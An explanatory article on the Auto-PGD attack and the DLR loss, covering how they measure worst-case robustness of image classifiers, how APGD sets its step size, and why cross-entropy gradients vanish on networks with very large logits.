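# Auto-PGD and the DLR loss: measuring worst-case robustness and ranking defences with one strong attack

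## What worst-case robustness is and why it is measured by attacking

Auto-PGD (APGD) is an algorithm for attacking image classifiers. Given a picture that a classifier labels correctly, it searches for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced APGD in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, together with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, a formula that scores how close an altered picture is to being mislabelled. Researchers use the pair mostly to measure robustness. They attack a classifier, count the pictures it still labels correctly, and rank defences (training methods and other modifications meant to make classifiers harder to fool) by that count.

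### Classifiers and the changes an attacker may make

A classifier here is a neural network that takes an input x, e.g. the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one raw score for each of K classes. These raw scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K, and the classifier decides for the class with the highest one. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

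The formula preserves the order of the scores, so the logits and the probabilities give the same decision.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong after getting the original right. Without a limit, anyone could defeat a classifier by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. It usually consists of all changes that have size at most ε in some norm and keep every pixel value in its valid range, such as 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The limit ε is called the perturbation budget.

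Two norms are most commonly used to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest amount by which any single pixel value moves. With ε = 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes), the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if they are scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009 each.

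These sets are chosen by convention. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the ℓ∞ set as a stand-in for inputs that look the same to a person, and left richer notions of similarity to future work. A robustness figure applies only to the threat model under which it was measured.

### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. If even one allowed change makes the classifier wrong, the input counts as an error. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any change also count as errors, so robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered data.

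Worst-case robustness is a much harsher standard than accuracy under random noise, and a linear score shows why. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with positive and negative weights that all have the same size a. If noise moves each value up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about ε·a·√d. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make all the effects add up, which moves the score by ε·a·d. That is √d times as far, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, even though no pixel value has moved further than under the noise.

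Something similar holds for deep networks, although they are not linear. Mądry and colleagues measured a network's loss (a number that grows as the network does worse on an input) at the worst points their attack could find. Even along the straight lines joining those points, the loss stayed considerably higher than at a random point in the allowed set. High clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's evaluation labelled 93.52% of unaltered test images correctly, but at ε = 8/255 their attacks found an adversarial example for every one of those images.

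### Why the worst case is out of reach for large networks

The allowed set around a single image is continuous and has thousands of dimensions, so nobody can test every point in it. An alternative is to reason about the network mathematically, which is called neural network verification. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is hard. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive value through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If every unit is fixed in one of these two states, the whole network is linear and standard methods can check it quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all cases efficiently. In practice, the Reluplex tool avoided most of this case-by-case checking and proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU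 units each, for which there are up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Verification tools have improved a lot since then, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still describe the field's central task as an open problem. The competition's vision transformers, small relatives of the architecture behind many current image models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's proposers shrank them to make verification feasible, and set ε to 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The competition also includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to check on it let the attacker change only one pixel.

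Some verification methods need less computation because they only bound the network's outputs. They compute a range guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce on the allowed set, and if the correct class scores highest throughout that range, the input is safe. But the range may be so wide that the method fails to certify inputs that are in fact robust. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied three such methods to one small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. One method certified 89.32% of the test digits, another 34.74% and the last 2.23%. All three figures are valid lower bounds on the same robust accuracy.

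### What an attack establishes

For most networks of practical interest, the only remaining option is to search for adversarial examples. For each test input, the evaluator looks for one within the threat model, then reports the share of inputs for which the search found none.

If a search for a harmful change succeeds, the input is vulnerable, and anyone can confirm this by running the altered input through the classifier, provided the classifier has no random component. Kaulen and colleagues use the same kind of check to settle disagreements between tools in the verification competition, accepting a claim that a property fails only if the tool provides a valid counterexample. If the search fails, the input may be robust or the search may have been poor. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a failed attack does not mean that no harmful change exists.

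The inputs that survive an attack include every robust input and possibly some vulnerable ones that the attack missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and any error makes the defence look better than it is. Finding more adversarial examples can only lower the measured figure. When two attacks on the same inputs under the same threat model give different figures, the lower one is closer to the true value.

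For a few networks, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and a proof gives a lower one. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network from Zhang and colleagues, who trained it with a loss that incorporates provable bounds so that its robustness would be easy to verify. The network labels 98.38% of unaltered digits correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, 93.96% survived AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed ensemble of four attacks, and they give a verified lower bound of 93.32%. (The best network in Zhang and colleagues' published table has 92.98% verified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy, so the tested network is probably from another training run.) Of the 10,000 test digits, the attacks broke 442 that the network otherwise labels correctly, a proof covers 9,332, and only 64 remain undecided.

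When run separately on the same network, the four attacks left between 93.97% and 96.84% of the digits correctly classified. An evaluator who had only the weakest attack would have overstated the robust accuracy by almost three percentage points, and could not have detected the error from the result alone.

Bounds this close together are unusual, and on harder data they come with lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the network with the best verified accuracy in the paper by Zhang and colleagues had 33.06% verified accuracy and 34.58% accuracy under attack, but only 45.98% clean accuracy. The most robust network in Croce and Hein's comparison at the same ε had 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. For a network like that, the attack's upper bound is normally the only one available, and how close it is to the true robust accuracy depends on how good the attack's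 search was.

### Projected gradient descent and its faults

To search efficiently, an attacker needs a quantity to maximise. The usual choice is the cross-entropy (CE) loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is close to zero when p_y is close to 1, and grows as p_y falls. But the attacker's real goal is to change the classifier's decision, and a higher loss does not always do that. If p_y falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.67 and the decision stays the same.

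Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the loss in repeated steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, and each step follows that direction and then returns to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ threat model the update is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P_S( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

Here L is the loss, η is the step size, and sign(·) keeps only the direction, up or down, for each pixel value. P_S is the projection onto the allowed set S. Under ℓ∞ it amounts to clipping: any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the permitted interval, and any value outside the valid pixel range goes back inside it. If a pixel value started at 0.50 with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) and a step takes it to 0.54, the projection puts it at 0.531. (The name says "descent" because one can equally describe the procedure as descending on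 the negative loss.)

Croce and Hein credit the attack to two papers. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) wanted to know whether adversarial examples still work when a classifier receives them through a phone camera. Their iterative method extended an earlier one-step attack to many steps, with clipping after each. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the formula. Mądry and colleagues then placed the method within a general theory and ran it from random starting points inside the allowed set, often many times per image.

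PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients from them. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Evaluators normally assume white-box access because they want to measure the worst case and because a defence should not depend on keeping the weights secret.

The same algorithm also serves as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and updates the weights on the altered inputs instead of the originals. Mądry and colleagues express this as a minimum over the weights θ of an average, over the data, of a maximum over allowed changes δ:

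min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. PGD may not find the true maximum, so the training doesn't guarantee robustness. This objection motivates the provable methods of Zhang and colleagues. Still, in 2020 Croce and Hein counted adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had defeated.

Mądry and colleagues were optimistic that PGD gets close to the inner maximum. For five images from each of two datasets, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima, though they conceded that isolated ones might exist. Later evidence makes this conjecture look too strong. APGD also relies on gradients alone, and on the networks of Mądry and colleagues it reached a higher loss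 than PGD did with any of the step sizes that Croce and Hein tried. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network fell modestly, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% under AutoAttack, but for some other defences the drop exceeded 30 points. Agreement among many restarts of one algorithm is evidence that the algorithm is consistent, but the losses it reaches can still be below the maximum.

One cause of the large errors is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them. The gradients may be zero, for instance, or point in the wrong direction. PGD then makes little progress, and the evaluator records the failed attack as robustness.

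Croce and Hein also found three faults in standard PGD itself. The most obvious is that the step size η never changes. A large fixed step keeps overshooting the peak of the loss, while a step small enough to settle there makes slow progress (at η = ε/100, a pixel value needs 100 steps to move from its original position to the edge of its interval). When they compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε across 49 models, ε/4 combined with momentum, which carries over part of the previous move, did best on average, but the best setting differed between classifiers. The 2ε step did best on a handful of defences and significantly worse than the smaller steps on most of the rest.

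PGD also does not adjust its steps to the number of iterations it is given. A run of 1,000 steps begins with the same 100 steps as a 100-step run from the same starting point, so it does not use the extra time to explore more widely early on. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss plateaued after a few iterations unless the step size was extremely small, and such small steps did not give better final results. Reporting that a defence survived "1,000-step PGD" therefore gives readers rather little information about how strong the attack was.

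Finally, PGD uses the same step size whether or not the loss has been rising, even after fifty steps of moving back and forth across a peak. APGD checks whether the loss is rising and adjusts the step size accordingly.

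## How Auto-PGD searches and sets its step size

Each iteration of PGD takes a gradient step followed by a projection. Croce and Hein added momentum, a record of the best point found so far, and a rule that halves the step size when progress stalls. The rule applies to each image separately, so two images in the same test can have different step sizes.

### One iteration

APGD takes a loss L, the allowed set S, a starting point x⁽⁰⁾ (the original image or a random point near it), a number of iterations N, an initial step size η and a list of checkpoints. The first iteration is an ordinary PGD step. APGD then stores the starting point or the new point, whichever has the higher loss, as x_max, the best point so far.

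Every later iteration begins by computing where PGD would go next:

z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P_S( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · d⁽ᵏ⁾ )

Here d⁽ᵏ⁾ is a direction derived from the gradient at the current point. APGD does not move all the way to z. It takes a fraction α of that move and adds a fraction 1 − α of its previous move, which is the momentum term:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P_S( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · (z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + (1 − α) · (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

Croce and Hein set α to 0.75. They included momentum because the early steps are very large, and they wanted each step to keep some of the previous step's direction.

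This example follows one pixel value with ε = 8/255 and η = 16/255, measuring its change from the original in units of 1/255. The first step would move the value to +16, but the projection limits it to +8. If the gradient now points downwards, PGD would move the value by −16, to −8. APGD takes three quarters of that move (−12) and adds a quarter of the previous move of +8 (+2), so the value ends up at −2. If the gradient points downwards again, PGD would again move the value to −8, a move of −6. APGD takes three quarters of that (−4.5) and adds a quarter of its previous move of −10 (−2.5), which would put the value at −9, outside the budget. The formula therefore has a second projection, which returns the value to −8.

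The direction d⁽ᵏ⁾ depends on the norm. For ℓ∞ it is the sign of the gradient, as in PGD, and for ℓ2 it is the gradient divided by its Euclidean length. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021), a later paper on a third norm, derives both as the change of a given size that raises the loss fastest if the loss is roughly linear nearby. Under ℓ∞ each pixel value has its own limit, so the best change moves every value by the full limit, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under ℓ2 the pixel values share a single limit, and the best change is proportional to the gradient. In both cases the overall magnitude of the gradient has no effect, and η alone sets how far the step goes.

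After each step, APGD replaces x_max with the new point if the new point has a higher loss. It returns x_max instead of the final point, so a bad last step doesn't lower the loss of the returned point.

### When the step size halves

APGD changes the step size η only at checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it checks the iterations since the previous one and halves η if either of two conditions holds.

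Condition 1 holds if fewer than 75% of those iterations raised the loss. If w_j is the current checkpoint and w_{j−1} the previous one, the condition is

(number of steps with L(x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾) > L(x⁽ⁱ⁾)) < ρ · (w_j − w_{j−1}), with ρ = 0.75

This count compares each point only with the one before it, regardless of the size of the change. A search can therefore cycle without making progress and still not trigger the condition. For example, if every three small rises are followed by one large fall that cancels them, the success rate is exactly 75% but there is no overall gain.

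Condition 2 deals with such cycles. It holds if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and APGD did not halve the step size at that checkpoint. The second requirement gives APGD one full period to find a better point with a newly halved step size, although Condition 1 can still cause another halving.

Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to x_max and continues from there. A smaller step confines the search to a smaller region, and the neighbourhood of the best known point is the natural place to look. (Evaluators also use random restarts, which are something else: a whole new run from a different starting point.)

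Choosing the step size this way requires no extra passes through the network, since APGD has already computed all the loss values it needs. A line search, the classical way to choose a step size, tries several step lengths in each iteration and has to evaluate the network for each one.

### A run of 100 iterations

Croce and Hein place the checkpoints at fixed fractions of the budget, w_j = ⌈p_j · N⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The fractions start from p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22 and continue with

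p_{j+1} = p_j + max( p_j − p_{j−1} − 0.03, 0.06 )

The first period thus takes up 22% of the budget. Each later period is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. The initial step size is 2ε. For N = 100 and ε = 8/255, this gives the following schedule:

| Checkpoint | Steps in the period | Improving steps needed to avoid Condition 1 | Step size afterwards if APGD halves every time (units of 1/255) |
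|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | no steps left |

The last column shows the fastest possible decline in step size. If the loss keeps rising and APGD keeps finding new best points, the step size stays at 16/255. In Croce and Hein's pseudocode, the checkpoint at 99 comes after the last step, so a halving there has no effect. The smallest step a 100-iteration run can take is therefore ε/64.

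The schedule is meant to move the search gradually from exploration to local improvement. A step of 2ε is as long as the whole interval in which a pixel value may move, so the search can cross the allowed set in one step. Croce and Hein made the first period the longest because covering the whole set matters, and they cite the success of random restarts in PGD as evidence. Later, with smaller steps, improvements are likely to be more frequent but smaller, and the checkpoints come closer together.

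Because the checkpoints are fractions of N, a longer run differs from a shorter one from early on. The first checkpoint comes at iteration 6 in a 25-iteration run and at iteration 220 in a 1,000-iteration run. Croce and Hein tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry and colleagues, and on networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They ran APGD with six iteration limits between 25 and 1,000, and compared it with 1,000-iteration runs of PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every limit, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. In longer runs, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, as one would expect if the longer exploration phase helps.

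### How much APGD gains over PGD

In a larger experiment, Croce and Hein tested 43 networks trained to be robust under ℓ∞, including many whose defences later turned out to be weak. They ran PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They repeated the comparison with three losses: CE, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and DLR. The CW loss is the margin between the logits of the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct class, and DLR divides that margin by another difference between logits.

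| Loss | Networks on which APGD did at least as well as the best of the six PGD versions | Mean robust accuracy, APGD | Mean robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The comparison in the second column is demanding for APGD because finding the best of six PGD versions for each network requires running all six, which takes six times as much computation as running one. The last column gives the single PGD setting that was most often the best.

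APGD's gain is small on ordinary adversarially trained networks. With the CE loss, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.81% robust accuracy under PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, and 44.56% under APGD. For the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, the figures were 61.79% and 61.47%. Across all 43 networks, the median difference is 0.25 percentage points, well below the mean of 0.84. A few networks with large differences raise the mean, and one of them, on which robust accuracy fell from 13.33% to 4.48%, accounts for almost a quarter of the total gain. The mean therefore depends a good deal on how many unusual defences Croce and Hein included.

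For ℓ2, APGD hardly improves on PGD. On six networks and with all three losses, APGD and the best PGD version never differed by more than 0.05 points.

The better argument for APGD is that it protects the evaluator from choosing a bad step size. On one CIFAR-10 defence, PGD without momentum on the DLR loss left 61.40% robust accuracy with a step of ε/10, 53.79% with ε/4 and 38.23% with 2ε. An evaluator who used only the smallest step would have overstated the robustness by more than 20 points. On another network, the largest step was worse than the smallest, as PGD on the CE loss left 48.83% with 2ε and 44.45% with ε/10. Without being tuned to either network, APGD left about 40% on the first, reasonably close to the best PGD result, and 43.30% on the second, lower than all six versions of PGD.

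### Where a fixed step does better

APGD did clearly worse than PGD on a small group of defences, and on these the best PGD version nearly always used the extreme step size of 2ε. One example is Zhang and Wang's 2019 defence, based on feature scattering. With the CE loss, PGD at 2ε without momentum reduced its robust accuracy to 57.31%, while APGD reduced it only to 62.03%.

At that step size, PGD moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to one edge of its allowed interval, wherever it was before, because 2ε is the interval's full width. The search jumps between corners of the allowed set rather than climbing the loss in the usual way, and the gradient at each corner determines the next corner. Croce and Hein call this an "informed random search". They think these defences probably distort the loss so much that ordinary gradient steps make no progress, whereas jumping between corners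 and keeping the best result still works to some extent. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

Croce and Hein's detailed results offer some support for this. PGD with momentum and a fixed step of 2ε left the feature-scattering network with 61.15% accuracy, much closer to APGD's figure than to the 57.31% without momentum. The same pattern appears on four other CIFAR-10 defences where plain 2ε steps did clearly better. So most of the gap seems to come from momentum, which shortens the jumps, and only a little from halving the step size. A run of APGD without momentum would settle this, but they do not report one.

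Neither attack gave a good estimate of this network's robustness with the CE loss. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 36.64%, so even the lower of the two figures was about 20 points too high. A better step-size rule cannot fix this, because the error comes from the CE loss, whose gradients steer the search in poor directions.

### How widely APGD explores

A large step size does not guarantee that the search moves far during the first phase of a run, which Croce and Hein describe as exploration. If a pixel value is at the edge of its interval and the gradient points outwards, the projection cancels that pixel's step. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) examined how far APGD moves and compared it with their own attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which uses the same step-size rule but combines each gradient with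 earlier search directions differently.

In experiments comparing the two attacks, APGD moved a shorter distance per iteration than ACG, and the projection undid more of its movement. On the networks where clustering of search points was plotted, APGD's ten most recent points were already close together early in the run, when the step size is largest.

They also measured whether the wrong class with the highest score, which the CW loss pushes the image towards, changed during the search. On CIFAR-10, it changed at least once for only 1.36% of images under APGD, compared with 42.47% under ACG. An APGD run therefore almost always keeps pushing towards the wrong class it started with, even if another would be easier to reach.

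To find out which phase matters, Yamamura and colleagues switched between plain gradient directions and ACG's directions in the middle of a run. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD caused the classifier to get 49.67% of test images wrong, and ACG 55.77%. Using ACG's directions while the step size was still 2ε and gradient directions afterwards also gave 55.77%, while the reverse order gave 50.85%. ACG's whole advantage on this network therefore came from the first phase. This is an extreme case, because the two attacks differed far more here than on any other network in the study, but it suggests that APGD's exploration phase is weaker than its local search. The local search works well, but it can only improve on the region that the first phase has found.

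### What a search path reveals

APGD uses how the loss changes during the attack to decide when to halve its step. The same information might also show how robust a network is, or whether an attack has worked. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined the first possibility with fixed-step PGD.

The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, and a network with two convolutional layers. Durgule trained one version on unaltered images and two with adversarial training, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, Durgule recorded every point of a 20-step PGD run and examined the loss, the similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the network first misclassified the image.

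Durgule reports that the two adversarially trained networks have similar loss curves, with mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the number of steps until failure indicates robustness better than the loss curve, which does not reveal it.

The comparison behind this conclusion is flawed because the loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, while the two accuracies come from attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar loss curves are unsurprising. The success of the steps-to-failure measure is not very informative either, because the images that never fail during the run are the same ones counted in robust accuracy.

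The result for gradients is more convincing. At the budget where both networks are about equally robust, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the first step (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other. An attack can therefore follow a smooth path on one network and an erratic path on another even when their robust accuracy is similar. The evidence comes from a single small architecture, and the study did not include APGD.

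An attack's loss can level off below the maximum. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD's loss levelled off below the values that APGD reached. In Durgule's test, the loss levelled off within 20 steps, which Durgule takes as a sign that the attack had roughly converged, but the flat curve does not show that it had found the maximum.

### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call APGD parameter-free, meaning that the user only has to tune the number of iterations. They used the same values of its other parameters for every network, dataset and norm in their evaluation: the momentum weight of 0.75, the 75% threshold, the initial step of 2ε, and the three numbers that determine the checkpoints (0.22, 0.03 and 0.06). The user still has to choose a loss and a number of restarts.

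Fixed values are useful because people who test their own defence have little incentive to look for the attack settings that work best against it, and a fixed attack doesn't leave that choice to them. But the values may not be the best ones for any particular network.

In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) used an automatic tuning tool to look for better values of the three checkpoint numbers on five CIFAR-10 networks. They settled on 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. For 100 iterations, this puts the checkpoints at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the attack keeps its initial step size for almost twice as long as under the original schedule. Robust accuracy changed by at most 0.21 percentage points. They measured this with a successor of ACG, so it is only indirect evidence about APGD, but it suggests that the exact position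 of the checkpoints is not very important on networks of this kind.

The original settings do not suit every threat model. The ℓ1 norm measures a change by the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, which favours large changes to a few values. *Mind the Box* introduces ℓ1-APGD for this norm, with its own rules for almost everything described above. Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the ℓ1 limit and then clipped the pixel values to their valid range, so they could not reach parts of the allowed set. ℓ1-APGD projects onto both constraints at once, with essentially the same amount of computation.

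It also controls how many pixel values each step may change. It starts with a fifth of them, and after every 4% of the iterations it sets a new number based on how many values the best point so far has altered. The step size starts at ε. When that number stops falling, the step size shrinks by a factor of 1.5, but never below ε/10. While the number is still falling, the step size returns to ε, whereas in the original APGD it can never grow. In a further variant, the attack spends the first 30% of its iterations with a budget of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε, and the rest within the real limit. Croce and Hein's reason is that the best points probably lie on the outer faces of the ℓ1 set, which are hard to reach from inside but easy to approach when the set is temporarily larger.

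## What the DLR loss changes

APGD's step-size rule controls how far each step goes, but the direction comes from the gradient of the loss. If that gradient is zero, no step size helps. With the CE loss, this happens on some networks because their logits are very large, which is unrelated to their robustness. Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss so that the overall scale of the logits would not affect it.

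### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Inserting the formula for the probability p_y into −log p_y gives the CE loss in terms of the logits:

CE(x, y) = −z_y + log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) )

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_y is −1. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the probability p_i. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is therefore

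∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i · ∇z_i

Because the probabilities add up to one, 1 − p_y equals the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, and the gradient simplifies to

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i · (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Each bracket is the direction that raises wrong class i relative to the correct class, and the CE loss weights it by p_i. When the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, all the weights are near zero, so the gradient shrinks.

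Very small gradients would do no harm in exact arithmetic, because APGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry under ℓ∞, and 10⁻⁵⁰ has the same sign as 1. But neural networks usually run in 32-bit single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Much smaller results underflow, meaning they become exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel value doesn't change. If that happens to every pixel value, the attack never leaves its starting point, which is an extreme case of gradient masking.

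Whether the CE gradient becomes zero depends on the gap between the two largest logits, because the runner-up's probability is at most exp(−gap). Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate that this happens once the gap exceeds about 103 in single precision. The threshold is about 17 in half precision (16 bits) and 744 in double precision (64 bits).

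In single precision, part of the gradient disappears well before that. The format has no numbers between 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 at a gap of about 17, and the term (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y becomes zero. What remains of the gradient still raises the wrong-class logits but no longer lowers the correct one.

### Dividing the logits by a constant

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the network makes the same decision on every input and its true robust accuracy doesn't change. Any change in its measured robust accuracy must come from the attack.

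Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran 100 iterations of PGD on the CE loss each time, with ε = 0.031 and 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD barely lowered the network's accuracy. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack work and give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

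The network labels 81.30% of the unaltered test images correctly. With the network's original logits, accuracy on the full test set fell to 79.67% under APGD-CE and to 41.16% under APGD-DLR-T, the targeted attack that uses the DLR loss. An evaluator who relied on the CE loss would have reported almost twice the robust accuracy measured with APGD-DLR-T.

The CE attack failed whatever the step size. In another experiment, APGD and six versions of PGD, with five restarts each, all left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, presumably because the steps were zero on nearly all images. The random starting points probably account for the few images these attacks did break.

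Yu and Xu measured gaps in the thousands between the two largest logits on this network. A gap of 5,000 causes underflow in both single and double precision, so switching to double precision would not have fixed the attack. Dividing by 1,000 reduces the gap to 5, which causes no underflow.

A developer can produce such large logits without meaning to. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* that training can reduce the CE loss by making the last layer's weights larger instead of changing their direction. This makes the logits larger, and the gradient may then vanish. A developer could also cause this on purpose by multiplying the logits by 1,000 after training.

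### From the CW loss to the DLR loss

One way to avoid vanishing weights is to drop the probabilities. The CW loss uses the logits directly:

CW(x, y) = −z_y + max_{i≠y} z_i

The CW loss is negative when the network classifies the input correctly and positive when a wrong class has the highest logit. An adversarial example therefore exists whenever the maximum of the CW loss over the allowed set is positive, whereas no particular value of the CE loss marks the point where the decision changes. The gradient of the CW loss is ∇z_j − ∇z_y, where j is the wrong class with the highest logit, and this difference has a weight of 1 however confident the network is.

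The CW loss still depends on scale, since multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the loss by 100. The DLR loss removes this dependence by dividing the margin by another difference of logits:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on are the classes in order of decreasing logit, so the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by that constant, so it cancels.

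The denominator has to be a difference of logits because adding a constant to every logit also leaves the decision unchanged. Dividing by a single logit would make the loss scale-invariant, but adding 100 to every logit would still change its value. When the numerator and denominator are both differences, the constant cancels in each.

If the network classifies x correctly, then π₁ is the correct class and the formula becomes

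DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_π2) / (z_y − z_π3)

For a correctly classified input, the loss lies between −1 and 0, because the second-largest logit is at least as large as the third-largest and so the numerator never exceeds the denominator. The loss is −1 when the second and third classes tie, and 0 when the second class ties with the correct class. A positive loss means the input is misclassified.

The targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class t. Replacing the best wrong logit by z_t in the numerator is not enough. If t ranks third, the numerator and denominator are then both z_y − z_π3, and the loss is −1 whatever the logits are. Its gradient is zero, so an attack on that class could not start. Croce and Hein therefore replace the third-largest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-largest:

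Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The targeted DLR loss is still invariant to shifting and rescaling the logits, and it now varies whichever class is the target. The attack needs a separate run for each target class, which takes more compute but usually finds more adversarial examples.

### A numerical example

Suppose a four-class network gives an image the logits 10, 8, 4 and 2, where the first class is correct. A second network is identical except that its logits are 100 times as large.

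| Quantity | Logits 10, 8, 4, 2 | Logits 1000, 800, 400, 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.879 | 1 in single precision |
| CE loss | 0.129 | 0 in single precision |
| Weight of the runner-up in the CE gradient | 0.119 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| CW loss | −2 | −200 |
| DLR loss | −2/6 = −1/3 | −200/600 = −1/3 |
| Targeted DLR loss, second class as target | −2/7 | −200/700 = −2/7 |

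The denominator of the targeted loss is 10 − (4 + 2)/2 = 7. The loss is −6/7 when the third class is the target and −8/7 when the fourth is, so the range from −1 to 0 applies only to the untargeted loss.

On the second network, the gap of 200 is well past the single-precision threshold, so all the weights in the CE gradient are stored as zero and a CE attack that starts from this image cannot move.

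### Why the CW loss survives most rescaling

In this example, the CW loss and its gradient both scale by a factor of 100, but APGD on the CW loss should follow the same path on both networks. The gradient's overall magnitude does not affect APGD's steps, and the rule for halving the step size depends only on whether the loss has risen. Only an extreme factor would change the path, by making the logits or gradients too large or too small for the number format.

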